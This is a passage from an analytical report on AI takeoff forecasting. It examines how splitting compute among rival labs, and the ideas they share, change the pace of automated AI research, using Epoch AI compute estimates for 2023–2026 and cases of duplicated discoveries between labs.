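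Takeoff continues in this model despite slowing returns, because the project's chip supply keeps growing. The AI Futures Project uses forecasts of the leading project's chip supply and human staff as inputs. When it lowered both forecasts in 2025, the predicted date for fully automated coding became about a year later. The chip forecast does not respond to what rivals buy, so the model cannot represent a leader using its revenue to outbid them, or several companies driving up the price of chips.

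The project also divides its chips between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions. One of the developers explained this choice in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, noting that a company seeking the best possible AI system by the end of the year should spend all its compute on experiments, then switch entirely to training. The developer thought it unnatural to impose such deadlines on the takeoff model. Real companies face similar deadlines when a competitor is about to release a new system, and may then train sooner and experiment less than the fixed proportions imply.

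### Where rivals' discoveries enter

The AI Futures Project does not discuss other companies' discoveries in its announcement of the model, and the summarised equations have no term for them. In those equations, software improves only through the modelled company's own research effort. But the model takes the recent growth of software efficiency as an input, and that growth already reflects ideas from other companies and universities.

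The effect is the same as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. The starting pace includes outside discoveries, and the model multiplies that entire pace as the project's own research speeds up. In terms of the spillover, σ, the model implicitly assumes that rivals' useful contributions always grow in step with the leader's. This is a fair approximation while several companies automate research together and ideas spread quickly, but a poor one if the leader pulls far ahead, because slower rivals would then discover little that it didn't already know.

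METR's trend is another field-wide element because it follows the best systems available at each date, whichever company made them. When a different company takes the lead, the trend continues with that company's systems, so it can rise faster than any one company's record. A forecast based on the trend therefore predicts when some company will reach a milestone, and a particular company should expect to reach it later. Consistent with this reading, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

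### The forecasts since December 2025

When the model appeared in December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, put his median date for the Automated Coder in late 2029. He did not expect any company to gain as large a lead as the fictional company does in AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario. Eli Lifland, another developer, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three years. By the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median to mid-2028.

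The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* then brought the group's forecasts forward slightly. The group also reported somewhat more confidence in them, because its modelling and evidence had improved.

In the AI Futures Project's December announcement, Kokotajlo wrote that a record of "coding uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up programmers' work, would be a much better basis for forecasts than METR's trend, if the data existed. Uplift measured inside one company would also suit a single-company model better than a field-wide trend. But it would not show how much of that company's progress comes from elsewhere. A company whose programmers work twice as fast does not advance twice as fast if many of its ideas come from competitors that have not sped up.

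## A worked example: five labs in place of one

Rival companies take chips away from one another, but they also supply one another with ideas. Davidson and Houlden's equation is simple enough to compare the two effects by hand. The example below compares a single pooled project that has a fixed stock of chips with five labs that each have a fifth of it. Davidson and Houlden did not apply the equation to competing labs, so the results are this report's illustration, not their forecast.

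### The pace of an isolated lab

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that the five labs start with identical software, and that none of them learns anything from the others. A lab with compute share s then has s times the labour and s times the experiment compute, so its research input is

R(lab) = (sL)^α · (sC)^(1−α) = s · R

The standard equation raises research input to the power λ, so

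pace of the lab = s^λ × pace of the pooled project

With λ at 0.6, a lab with a fifth of the chips runs at 0.2^0.6 = 0.38 times the pace of a single lab with all of them. A lab with half the chips would run at 0.66 times that pace, and a lab with a tenth at 0.25 times. Because α is 0.5, having fewer AI researchers and running fewer experiments contribute equally to the slowdown.

The rule holds for any formula in which cutting every ingredient to a fifth cuts research input to a fifth, however easily labour can replace compute. One example is the model in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), where human and AI researchers divide up tasks that all need doing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* has no separate term for experiments, and compute enters its equation directly as C^λ, which gives the same result.

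How well labour replaces compute matters more for the absolute pace. In one calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, because they would run short of compute for experiments. Each of five isolated labs would face such a limit with a fifth of the experiment compute.

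### The same path at a slower speed

The factor s^λ multiplies the rate of progress at every level of software, so an isolated lab passes through the same levels as the pooled project but takes 5^0.6 = 2.6 times as long to reach each one. The table applies this to the central run described earlier, in which software initially doubles every 11 days.

| | Pooled project | One of five isolated labs |
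|---|---|---|
| First doubling of software | 11 days | 30 days |
| Fastest doubling | Just under 10 days | 26 days |
| When the fastest doubling begins | Day 83 | Day 219 |
| Doublings in the first year | 26 | About 13.5 |
| AI progress in the first year, at the old rate | A little over 3 years | 1.7 years |
| Time to complete 26 doublings | 1 year | 2.6 years |

The returns to software research, r, do not depend on compute, so if progress accelerates in the pooled project, it also accelerates in each of the five labs, but later. The ceiling on software does not change this, because r declines as software improves, not as time passes.

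Stretching also gives a way to reinterpret Davidson and Houlden's published probabilities. An isolated lab makes as much progress in a year as the pooled project makes in 4.6 months. If λ is 0.6 in every run, the isolated lab's chance of making three years of progress in one year is therefore a little above 41%, the published figure for four months, compared with 57% for the pooled project. Its chance of making ten years of progress in one year is a little above 12%, compared with 18% for the pooled project.

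### Adding spillovers

Now let the spillover, σ, rise above zero, with no delay, and suppose for the moment that no two labs discover the same thing. With N equal labs, each one's pace relative to the pooled project is

N^(−λ) × (1 + σ(N−1))

The first factor represents the lab's own research, and the second adds what it picks up from the other N − 1 labs. For five labs, the formula becomes 0.38 × (1 + 4σ). At a spillover of σ = 0.2, each lab runs at 0.69 of the pooled pace.

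Setting the formula equal to 1 gives the spillover at which the labs lose nothing by being separate:

break-even σ = (N^λ − 1)/(N − 1)

Five labs need a spillover of (2.63 − 1)/4 = 0.41, two need 0.52, and ten need 0.33. When there are more labs, each does less research of its own but has more rivals to learn from.

The path is still a stretched or compressed copy of the pooled one, and r stays at 1.2, because all five labs automate together and the flow of outside ideas grows in step with each lab's own research. In the earlier case, one company automated its research while outsiders carried on as before, which lowered the company's own returns.

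With full sharing (a σ of 1), each lab progresses at 5^0.4 = 1.90 times the pooled pace. Merely dividing the same chips and the same number of AI researchers among five organisations almost doubles the pace of progress.

### Crowding within a lab or across the field

That last result is suspect because the formula applies λ to each lab separately, which assumes that researchers slow down their colleagues but never researchers at other labs. Under that assumption, more labs would always be better, provided they shared everything. Fifty of them would progress at 4.8 times the pooled pace. But a single project could do the same by dividing itself into fifty independent teams that share all their results. If that worked, a well-run project would already have done it, and competition between labs would bring no further gain.

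Whether the gain is real depends on what causes λ to be below 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists duplicated work and coordination problems. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that experiments have "serial depth", meaning some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones.

Coordination costs arise mostly inside an organisation. A lab with a fifth as many AI researchers has fewer plans to reconcile and less work to combine, so dividing the industry among five labs could reduce these costs. It would not reduce serial depth, because each lab would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Duplication occurs between labs as well as within them.

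Suppose instead that λ is below 1 entirely because researchers anywhere in the field tend to find the same things. An isolated lab still makes 0.38 of the pooled project's discoveries, and five labs together make 1.90 times as many as the project would. But the five labs draw on the same ideas as the pooled project, so only 1.00 of that 1.90 consists of different discoveries, and the remaining 47% are repeats. Each lab is missing the 0.62 that its rivals have found and it has not. If it gains a fraction σ of those discoveries, its pace is

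N^(−λ) + σ × (1 − N^(−λ))

| Spillover (σ) | Pace if crowding occurs only within each lab | Pace if crowding occurs across the field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.00 |

If crowding occurs across the field, the labs match the pooled project only when they share everything, and they never overtake it. The two columns are the same when labs share nothing and differ most when they share everything. A modeller who is confident that labs keep their secrets can therefore ignore where crowding occurs, but if labs share about half of their progress, it determines whether dividing the industry speeds up or slows down research.

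The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth at high spillovers, because only coordination costs clearly support the left-hand one, and a pooled project of AI researchers might keep those low. Trammell notes that new copies of an AI system can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. There are reasons to expect some gain from separate labs, however. Trammell also notes that copies of one AI system have closely correlated biases, so five labs with different systems might repeat each other less than five teams at one lab would. (Evidence on how much rival labs actually duplicate comes later.)

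A pooled project might also have more AI researchers than it can use. In standard models, doubling the researchers always raises the pace by the same proportion. Trammell considers this implausible and argues that only a finite number can work productively at once. Suppose one organisation can use at most 40% of the research input that all the chips together could supply. The pooled project then wastes the other 60%, while each of the five labs can use its full 20%. An isolated lab would have half the project's useful input and run at 0.5^0.6 = 0.66 of the project's pace, instead of 0.38 without the limit.

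### How much depends on λ

Davidson and Houlden do not use λ in the same way throughout their paper. In the main equation it applies to all of research input. When they estimate the initial speed-up from automation, they apply it to parallel labour alone:

growth rate of S = L^α · C^(1−α) · S^(−β), where L = (parallel labour)^λ

This version assumes that researchers crowd each other but experiments do not. Running a fifth as many AI researchers, at unchanged speed, multiplies the pace by 0.2^(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.2^0.3. A fifth of the experiment compute multiplies it by 0.2^0.5. The exponent on a lab's share is therefore 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 instead of 0.6, and an isolated lab's pace is 0.28 instead of 0.38. The returns to software research are λα/β in both versions, so the difference doesn't affect whether progress accelerates.

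The next table shows the results for five labs with a range of exponents. It uses the first spillover formula, with no overlap between labs.

| Exponent on compute share | Isolated pace | Time to reach the same software | Break-even σ | Pace with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 1.6 times as long | 0.16 | 3.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 2.6 times as long | 0.41 | 1.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 3.1 times as long | 0.52 | 1.62 |
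| 0.8 | 0.28 | 3.6 times as long | 0.66 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 5 times as long | 1 | 1 |

An exponent of 0.3 corresponds to the lower end of Davidson and Houlden's range if α stays at 0.5. The 0.7 figure comes from Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 in that model delays full automation by about five years under Davidson's best-guess settings.

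Past growth rates cannot show which row is right, because they identify λ only in combination with the other exponents. Davidson's hardware figures and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the returns to making AI more efficient have the same limitation. With α at 0.5, an r of 1.2 is equally consistent with a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.125 or a λ of 1 and a β of 0.42. An isolated lab takes 1.6 times as long as the pooled project in the first case and 5 times as long in the second. Knowing whether software progress will accelerate is therefore not enough to estimate how much dividing the industry would slow it.

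### The one-off delay in training

Besides affecting the speed of research, a smaller share of chips limits the size of training runs, which has a different effect on dates. If each of the five labs uses the same fraction of its chips for training as the pooled project would, its largest run has a fifth of the compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude less. Davidson and Houlden put the recent growth of effective compute in AI training at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a lab needs 0.7 years, or about eight months, to reach the size of run that the pooled project can do today.

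This delay stays at eight months from one training run to the next, as long as the lab's share and the growth rate stay the same. But the research slowdown accumulates, so the lab falls further behind over time. An isolated lab reaches the pooled project's one-year level of software about 20 months after the project does, and its two-year level 39 months after.

The eight-month figure also depends on the lab's chip supply growing as fast as everyone else's. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone multiply effective compute by about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a lab that bought no new chips would need about 15 months to make up a factor of five. Automated research would shorten the delay. At eight times the recent pace, training efficiency doubles every 23 days instead of every six months, so a fivefold improvement takes about 53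 days. An isolated lab running at 0.38 of that pace would need about four and a half months.

The post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* combines the two effects in a modified version of the AI Futures Model. It compares how long a company takes to get from one milestone to the next in two cases. In both, the company's compute stops growing at the first milestone, and in the second it also falls to a tenth. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and training. In the median simulation, the company takes about six times as long with the cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

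The modification matters because most takeoff models multiply all past training compute by the current level of software. In such a model, a sudden cut in compute either wipes out training that the company has already done or has too little effect, because each new algorithm also improves old training runs. The post instead applies an improvement only to training done after its discovery. Progress then falls tenfold at first and recovers as better algorithms make each remaining chip more useful. The recovery is only partial because the company runs fewer experiments and needs better software to reach the same capability with less training.

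A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies an exponent of 0.78, since 10^0.78 is about 6. That exponent gives a 3.5-fold slowdown for a fivefold cut, and the ends of the interval give 2.4 and 4.3. The median of 3.5 is close to the 3.6 from applying λ only to labour, while the main version's 2.6 is near the lower end. This supports the general size of the effect but doesn't measure λ, because the post's figure also includes the training delay and relies partly on a poll of AI researchers about how much experiment compute matters.

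### What the example leaves out

The results compare two hypothetical arrangements. Multiplying a published forecast by 0.38 would be a mistake, because its starting pace already comes from a divided industry. If crowding occurs only within labs, five equal labs with a spillover of 0.2 run at 0.69 times the pooled pace, and merging them would speed up research to 1.46 times its current pace. With a spillover of 0.6, they run at 1.29 times the pooled pace, and merging them would slow research to 0.77 times its current pace. Without an estimate of the spillover, σ, even the direction of the correction is unknown.

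Equal labs also remain equal forever, so the example can't show whether one lab would pull ahead, which is one of the main things people want a takeoff model to predict. If one lab had better software, each of its chips would run more AI researchers, and 20% of the chips would give it more than 20% of the labour. The s^λ rule would then understate its pace. If a lab's share of the chips grew, its path would no longer be a stretched copy of the pooled one. Labs may also differ in the quality of their AI systems' research taste, which drives the fastest takeoffs in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. A lab with few chips but unusually good taste could outpace a larger rival.

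The spillover might not stay constant either. Researchers who change employers take ideas with them, but Trammell expects that AI models will not leave a lab to start a competitor. Automating research could therefore close off one way ideas spread, just as each lab begins to produce them faster. The formula also assumes that labs receive rivals' discoveries immediately. A three-month delay would do a lab little harm at the recent pace, when software doubled about once in that time, but in the pooled central run software doubles eight times in the first three months.

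Finally, some steps in research may take a minimum amount of time however many chips a lab has. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the "generation time", and argues that it is very unlikely to shrink towards zero. Such a minimum would slow the pooled project first. Suppose that each doubling of software requires one trip around the loop and that a trip takes at least 30 days. The pooled project would then need at least 30 days per doubling instead of 11, while an isolated lab, whose doublings already take 26 to 30 days, would hardly slow down. For about the first 15 doublings, the two would advance at the same speed, so dividing the chips among five labs would not slow progress.

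## How the world's AI compute was divided, 2023 to 2026

In the worked example, each of five labs had a fifth of the chips. Real developers have unequal amounts, and a large part of the world's AI compute is used for other things, such as choosing which videos and advertisements people see. Few developers say how much they use, but Epoch AI has published detailed outside estimates for five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX).

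### Estimating compute from power and spending

The estimates are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts other chips by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each one can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips it added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier. Dividing the power by what each type of chip draws gives about 100,000 H100-equivalents for 2023, 384,000 for 2024 and 1.74 million for 2025.

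Several steps in this conversion are uncertain. OpenAI may have rounded its figures by up to 50 megawatts, the delay between sale and use may be from half a quarter to two quarters, and there is perhaps a 10% chance that the disclosed power includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with random values for these inputs, and the middle 90% of results for 2025 lie between 1.25 and 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices gives 1.64 million, which is close to the power-based estimate. The two methods differ more for 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

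The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because its 2025 figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo OpenAI sent to its own investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's own chips.

| Developer | End of 2024, millions (90% range) | End of 2025, millions (90% range) | Growth in 2025 | Share of the world's operating compute, end of 2025 |
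|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 (0.28–0.49) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 4.5 times | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 3.8 times | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5.7 times | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 (0.12–0.48) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4.0 times | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 (0.17–0.24) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 3.0 times | 4–5% |
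| All five | 1.46 | 6.13 | 4.2 times | 38–51% |

The 2025 medians come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The shares in the last column depend on an uncertain world total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. In that May article, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15% of operating compute and the five developers together for under half. The September medians agree, except that the five developers' share is just over half if the lowest world total is used.

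These ranges are too wide to show which company had the most compute. DeepMind's median was slightly above OpenAI's at the end of 2024 and slightly below it a year later, and the ranges overlap heavily in both years. The "leading company" in a single-company forecast may therefore lead in models or revenue without having the most chips.

### Owning chips and using them

Ranking companies by the compute they own would give a very different order. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent almost everything they use.

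Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but probably only about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves the cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and also runs Google's Gemini models for companies. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. By that estimate, counting everything Google owns would overstate DeepMind's compute about threefold. Meta's total needs a similar correction, because roughly half of its chips probably run its recommendation systems.

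Rivals also rent compute to one another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year, of which about 1.1 million were left for SpaceXAI. If SpaceXAI cut its research in proportion, the central λ of 0.6 implies that an isolated lab in its position would slow by about 13%. SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026.

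Deals like these can make compute more concentrated without anyone building a new data centre. A developer whose models earn little may make more money by supplying compute to a stronger competitor than by training its own systems. The worked example excludes this possibility because the five labs' shares are fixed.

Some compute is hard to assign. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI cannot move those chips to research, so a takeoff model should exclude them from OpenAI's share, as the estimates above do.

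### Growing by taking a larger share

A developer's compute grows by the growth factor of the world's compute times the growth factor of the developer's share. In 2025 the computing power of the world's AI chips roughly tripled while OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold, so OpenAI's share rose by about half.

Growth of this kind has a limit. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. After t years their share is

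share = 20% × (4/3)^t

which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Soon afterwards there would be nothing left to take.

Several developers together would reach the limit much sooner than one alone. At the same rates, OpenAI, starting from 11 to 15% of the world's AI compute, could keep growing for about seven years. The five developers together, starting from 38 to 51%, would use every chip in the world in two to three and a half years. A modeller who extrapolates one company's chip supply would see no problem until the early 2030s, while one who extrapolates the supply of all five would expect the trend to break in 2028 or 2029.

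Once this headroom is gone, a developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only if it takes chips from other leading developers. Tenfold growth takes 20 months if compute quadruples each year, 25 months if it triples and 30 months if it grows two and a half times. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point, since chips will keep improving and companies can still train new models on the compute they have. But sustaining fourfold annual growth would require worldwide spending, already near a trillion dollars a year, to more than double annually.

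On the latest figures, the headroom appears to be shrinking faster than in the illustration. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that total capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Over the same period, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both companies' compute quadruples each year while the world's grows 2.6 times, a joint share of 20% would double in about 19 months.

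Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a more aggressive forecast in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI would together take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40 to 50% in 2027, and would control most of the world's usable compute towards the end of 2028.

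That last claim requires the pair to take about three-quarters of the compute added in 2028, which would bring them to 60% of the world total. This assumes that they began 2026 with 17.5%, that the total multiplies by 2.5 each year, and that they take 30% of the additions in 2026 and 45% in 2027, bringing them to 25% and then 37%. If they took only half of the additions in 2028, they would end that year with 45%. Patel doubts they could take three-quarters at near current prices, and thinks they might have to pay $25 million to $50 million a year for each megawatt instead of the usual $10 million to $15 million. They could afford this only if their models keep earning far more per chip than anyone else's, which depends on being free to release their best ones.

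### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean (2025) predicted in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25 times a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and production expanding 1.65 times. Dean expected the leading company (OpenAI in Dean's example) to increase its share 1.5 times a year, so its compute would grow about 3.4 times a year.

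| Quantity | Dean, April 2025 | From Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | About 6.7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 460,000 | 384,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.56 million (at 3.4 times a year) | 1.74 million |
| OpenAI's share of the stock, end of 2025 | 9% | 9% |

(These shares are of all chips sold, including those awaiting installation, so OpenAI's is lower than in the earlier table.)

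Dean's totals for the end of 2025 were close, partly because starting figures that were too high offset growth rates that were too low. The predicted 1.5-fold rise in OpenAI's share was almost exactly right. Dean's world total for the end of 2026 is 40 million, but the real figure will be about 52 million if the recent growth of 2.6 times holds for the whole year. If OpenAI's compute quadruples again, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, it would have about 7 million by then, which is what Dean projects the leading developer will use in the first quarter of 2027.

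The forecast was less accurate about the other companies. Dean expected that by the end of 2027 OpenAI would have 20% of the world's compute, Google's work on advanced AI 16%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 11%, and that xAI would keep all its chips for itself. Instead SpaceX began renting computing capacity to Anthropic, and Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI each to end 2026 with more than five gigawatts. So a forecast can be nearly right about the leader's compute and still miss how close its nearest rival is.

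Dean's estimate of how the leader uses its chips also looks doubtful. Dean puts 40% into training runs in 2025 and only 5% into research experiments, with the share for experiments rising to 35% by late 2027. According to Patel, labs have been using about 50% of their compute for research, 10% to develop the final model and 40% to serve customers. The categories do not match exactly, because Patel's research figure probably includes work that Dean counts as training or data generation. Still, a lab that already gives half its chips to research cannot increase its compute for experiments sevenfold by reallocating what it has.

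### Which share a takeoff model requires

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses the fraction of the world's compute that goes into the largest training run. Patel says the first stage of training Anthropic's Mythos model, called pre-training, used under 200 megawatts for about two months. Relative to the 1.4 gigawatts Anthropic had at the end of 2025, that is at most a seventh of its chips for a sixth of a year, or 2.4% of its yearly compute. Anthropic had 7 to 10% of the world's compute, so the run used about 0.2% of the world's yearly total.

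Davidson's estimate for 2022 was 0.01%, with a ceiling near 10%. The fraction has since risen about twentyfold in roughly four years. Davidson assumed a tenfold rise every three years, which would multiply the fraction by 10^(4/3), or about 22, over the same period. The match may be luck, because Davidson's 2022 figure could be wrong by a factor of ten and Patel's figure leaves out later stages of training. The run's fraction was still only about one-fiftieth of the ceiling. The difficulty of making chips in many places work on one model, which Patel describes, probably limited the run's size more than Anthropic's share of the world's chips did.

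Models of automated research, such as Davidson and Houlden's, use a developer's research compute rather than its total compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute, or nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents, for research and development. Epoch AI finds it plausible that DeepMind used more, and says that most of Anthropic's spending on compute went to research and training. If Anthropic used 60% of its compute for research, it had 82% as much research compute as OpenAI, but 68% as much total compute. With λ at 0.6, an isolated Anthropic would do research at 0.89 times OpenAI's pace, compared with 0.80 if the calculation used total compute.

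Total compute matters for *GATE* and other models of the wider economy because, in these models, the chips that serve customers do the automated work. It also sets an upper limit on research compute, because a developer can move its own chips from serving customers to running experiments. Patel thinks better models are worth more to the leading labs than current sales, and so expects the labs to move chips this way even as each chip earns more.

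A modeller also has to choose which total to measure a developer's share against. OpenAI had 28% of the five developers' combined compute, and SpaceXAI had 10%. If each worked in isolation with a research budget proportional to its compute, OpenAI would progress at 0.47 times the pace of a merger of all five and SpaceXAI at 0.25 times, compared with 0.38 for each equal lab in the worked example. OpenAI's pace would be 0.26 to 0.31 times that of a single project with all the world's compute. A forecast that pools the world's compute would therefore overstate an isolated OpenAI's speed more than threefold, and one that pools the five developers' compute would overstate it about twofold.

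### How crowded the frontier is

Training runs are spread more evenly than research budgets. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models released each year will have at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest model so far. The median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. Six to eight of them would have at least about a third of the largest model's compute.

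To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning project the total compute spent on training and divide it among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023, when about nine-tenths of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The result depends heavily on the largest run's share of the total, which they vary between 5% and 50%. At most two developers could train at that scale if the share were 50%, and up to twenty if it were 5%. Tested on past years, the method gave ranges that included the actual counts, which were 7, 19, 16 and 11 for 2020 to 2023.

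Part of their growth estimate comes from Dean's factor of 3.4, which they treat as the growth of compute for all AI work, although Dean's forecast applies it only to the leading company's compute. The mistake should barely affect their forecast of the number of models near the frontier, because that number depends on how developers divide the total compute and not on how fast the total grows. It matters more for their forecasts of how many models will pass a fixed threshold.

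Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a tenfold gap in training compute puts a developer at the lower edge of the group only about a year behind. However, the count is of models, and one company may release several, so fifteen models could come from fifteen developers or from only five. The count also omits systems that companies keep for internal use.

Labs that train models of similar size may still differ in their ability to improve them. Patel thinks most leading Chinese labs have at most about 200 megawatts in total. A lab with that much could match the Mythos pre-training run if it stopped all its other work for two months. Anthropic would still have had more than a gigawatt for experiments and customers during its own run.

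## How much research do rival labs duplicate?

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in the theory of computation that had been open since 1979. OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. A shortcut gives the determinant of an n-by-n table in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n, and Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many experts thought they would have to settle this conjecture before the P versus NP problem.

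Anthropic and OpenAI proved the same central result, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thought their techniques looked similar (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Both proofs compress the calculation in some way and finish with diagonalisation, an old method that constructs something different from every item on a list. Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound on the number of steps, with an exponent of (log n)^(4/3) compared with OpenAI's (log n)^(5/4). *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI's paper also covers methods that only approximate the permanent. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and OpenAI's is 30, but OpenAI's version for the proof checker Lean has 440,000 lines to Anthropic's 73,000.

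The second proof therefore added something, though far less than the first. Neither company has disclosed how long its models worked, so we don't know how much work the second proof took. OpenAI says, without offering evidence, that it had the result on 6 November. If that is right, and Anthropic's models were still working on the problem, OpenAI could have saved Anthropic up to 17 days of work by publishing at once.

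Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have announced similar results almost together at least twice. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that on 26 October both companies announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came 12 hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced closely related results. Quanta Magazine notes that both teams relied heavily on the same earlier work. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster also alleged that rumours of the pair's method had reached OpenAI. Near-simultaneous results may therefore owe something to a leak, in which case they are partly evidence of spillover.

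These cases are a poor guide to the overall rate of duplication. Two labs solving the same famous problem makes news, but nobody reports on problems that only one lab attempted. Shared failures are just as hard to see. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems. *Open No More*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), notes that OpenAI's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so the full list must have had more than 3,700. If a rival worked through a similar list, most of the overlap would be failed attempts that neither company published.

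### Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

An earlier example comes from AI research itself, where five companies did much of the same work in under six months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Google released a reasoning model in December, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot each released one on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic followed in late February.

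DeepSeek and Moonshot published papers on the same day that reached much the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, worked well when it mainly rewarded correct final answers. It did not need a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, or an elaborate search through possible steps. DeepSeek's paper listed those two techniques among its unsuccessful attempts, which helped other labs avoid repeating failures that they might have repeated if DeepSeek had kept them secret.

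This differs from the VP ≠ VNP case in two ways. First, OpenAI's release had already shown that the approach worked, although the company hid the model's full reasoning and most of the training method. Second, each company ended up with a model it could sell, so the repeated research was valuable to the company that did it, even where it added little to the industry's overall know-how.

### What economists have measured

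The standard equation adapts a 1995 model by Charles Jones, which raises the number of researchers to the power λ to allow for "stepping on toes". Trammell explains this adjustment by pointing out that a second identical factory doubles output, but a second copy of a paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing.

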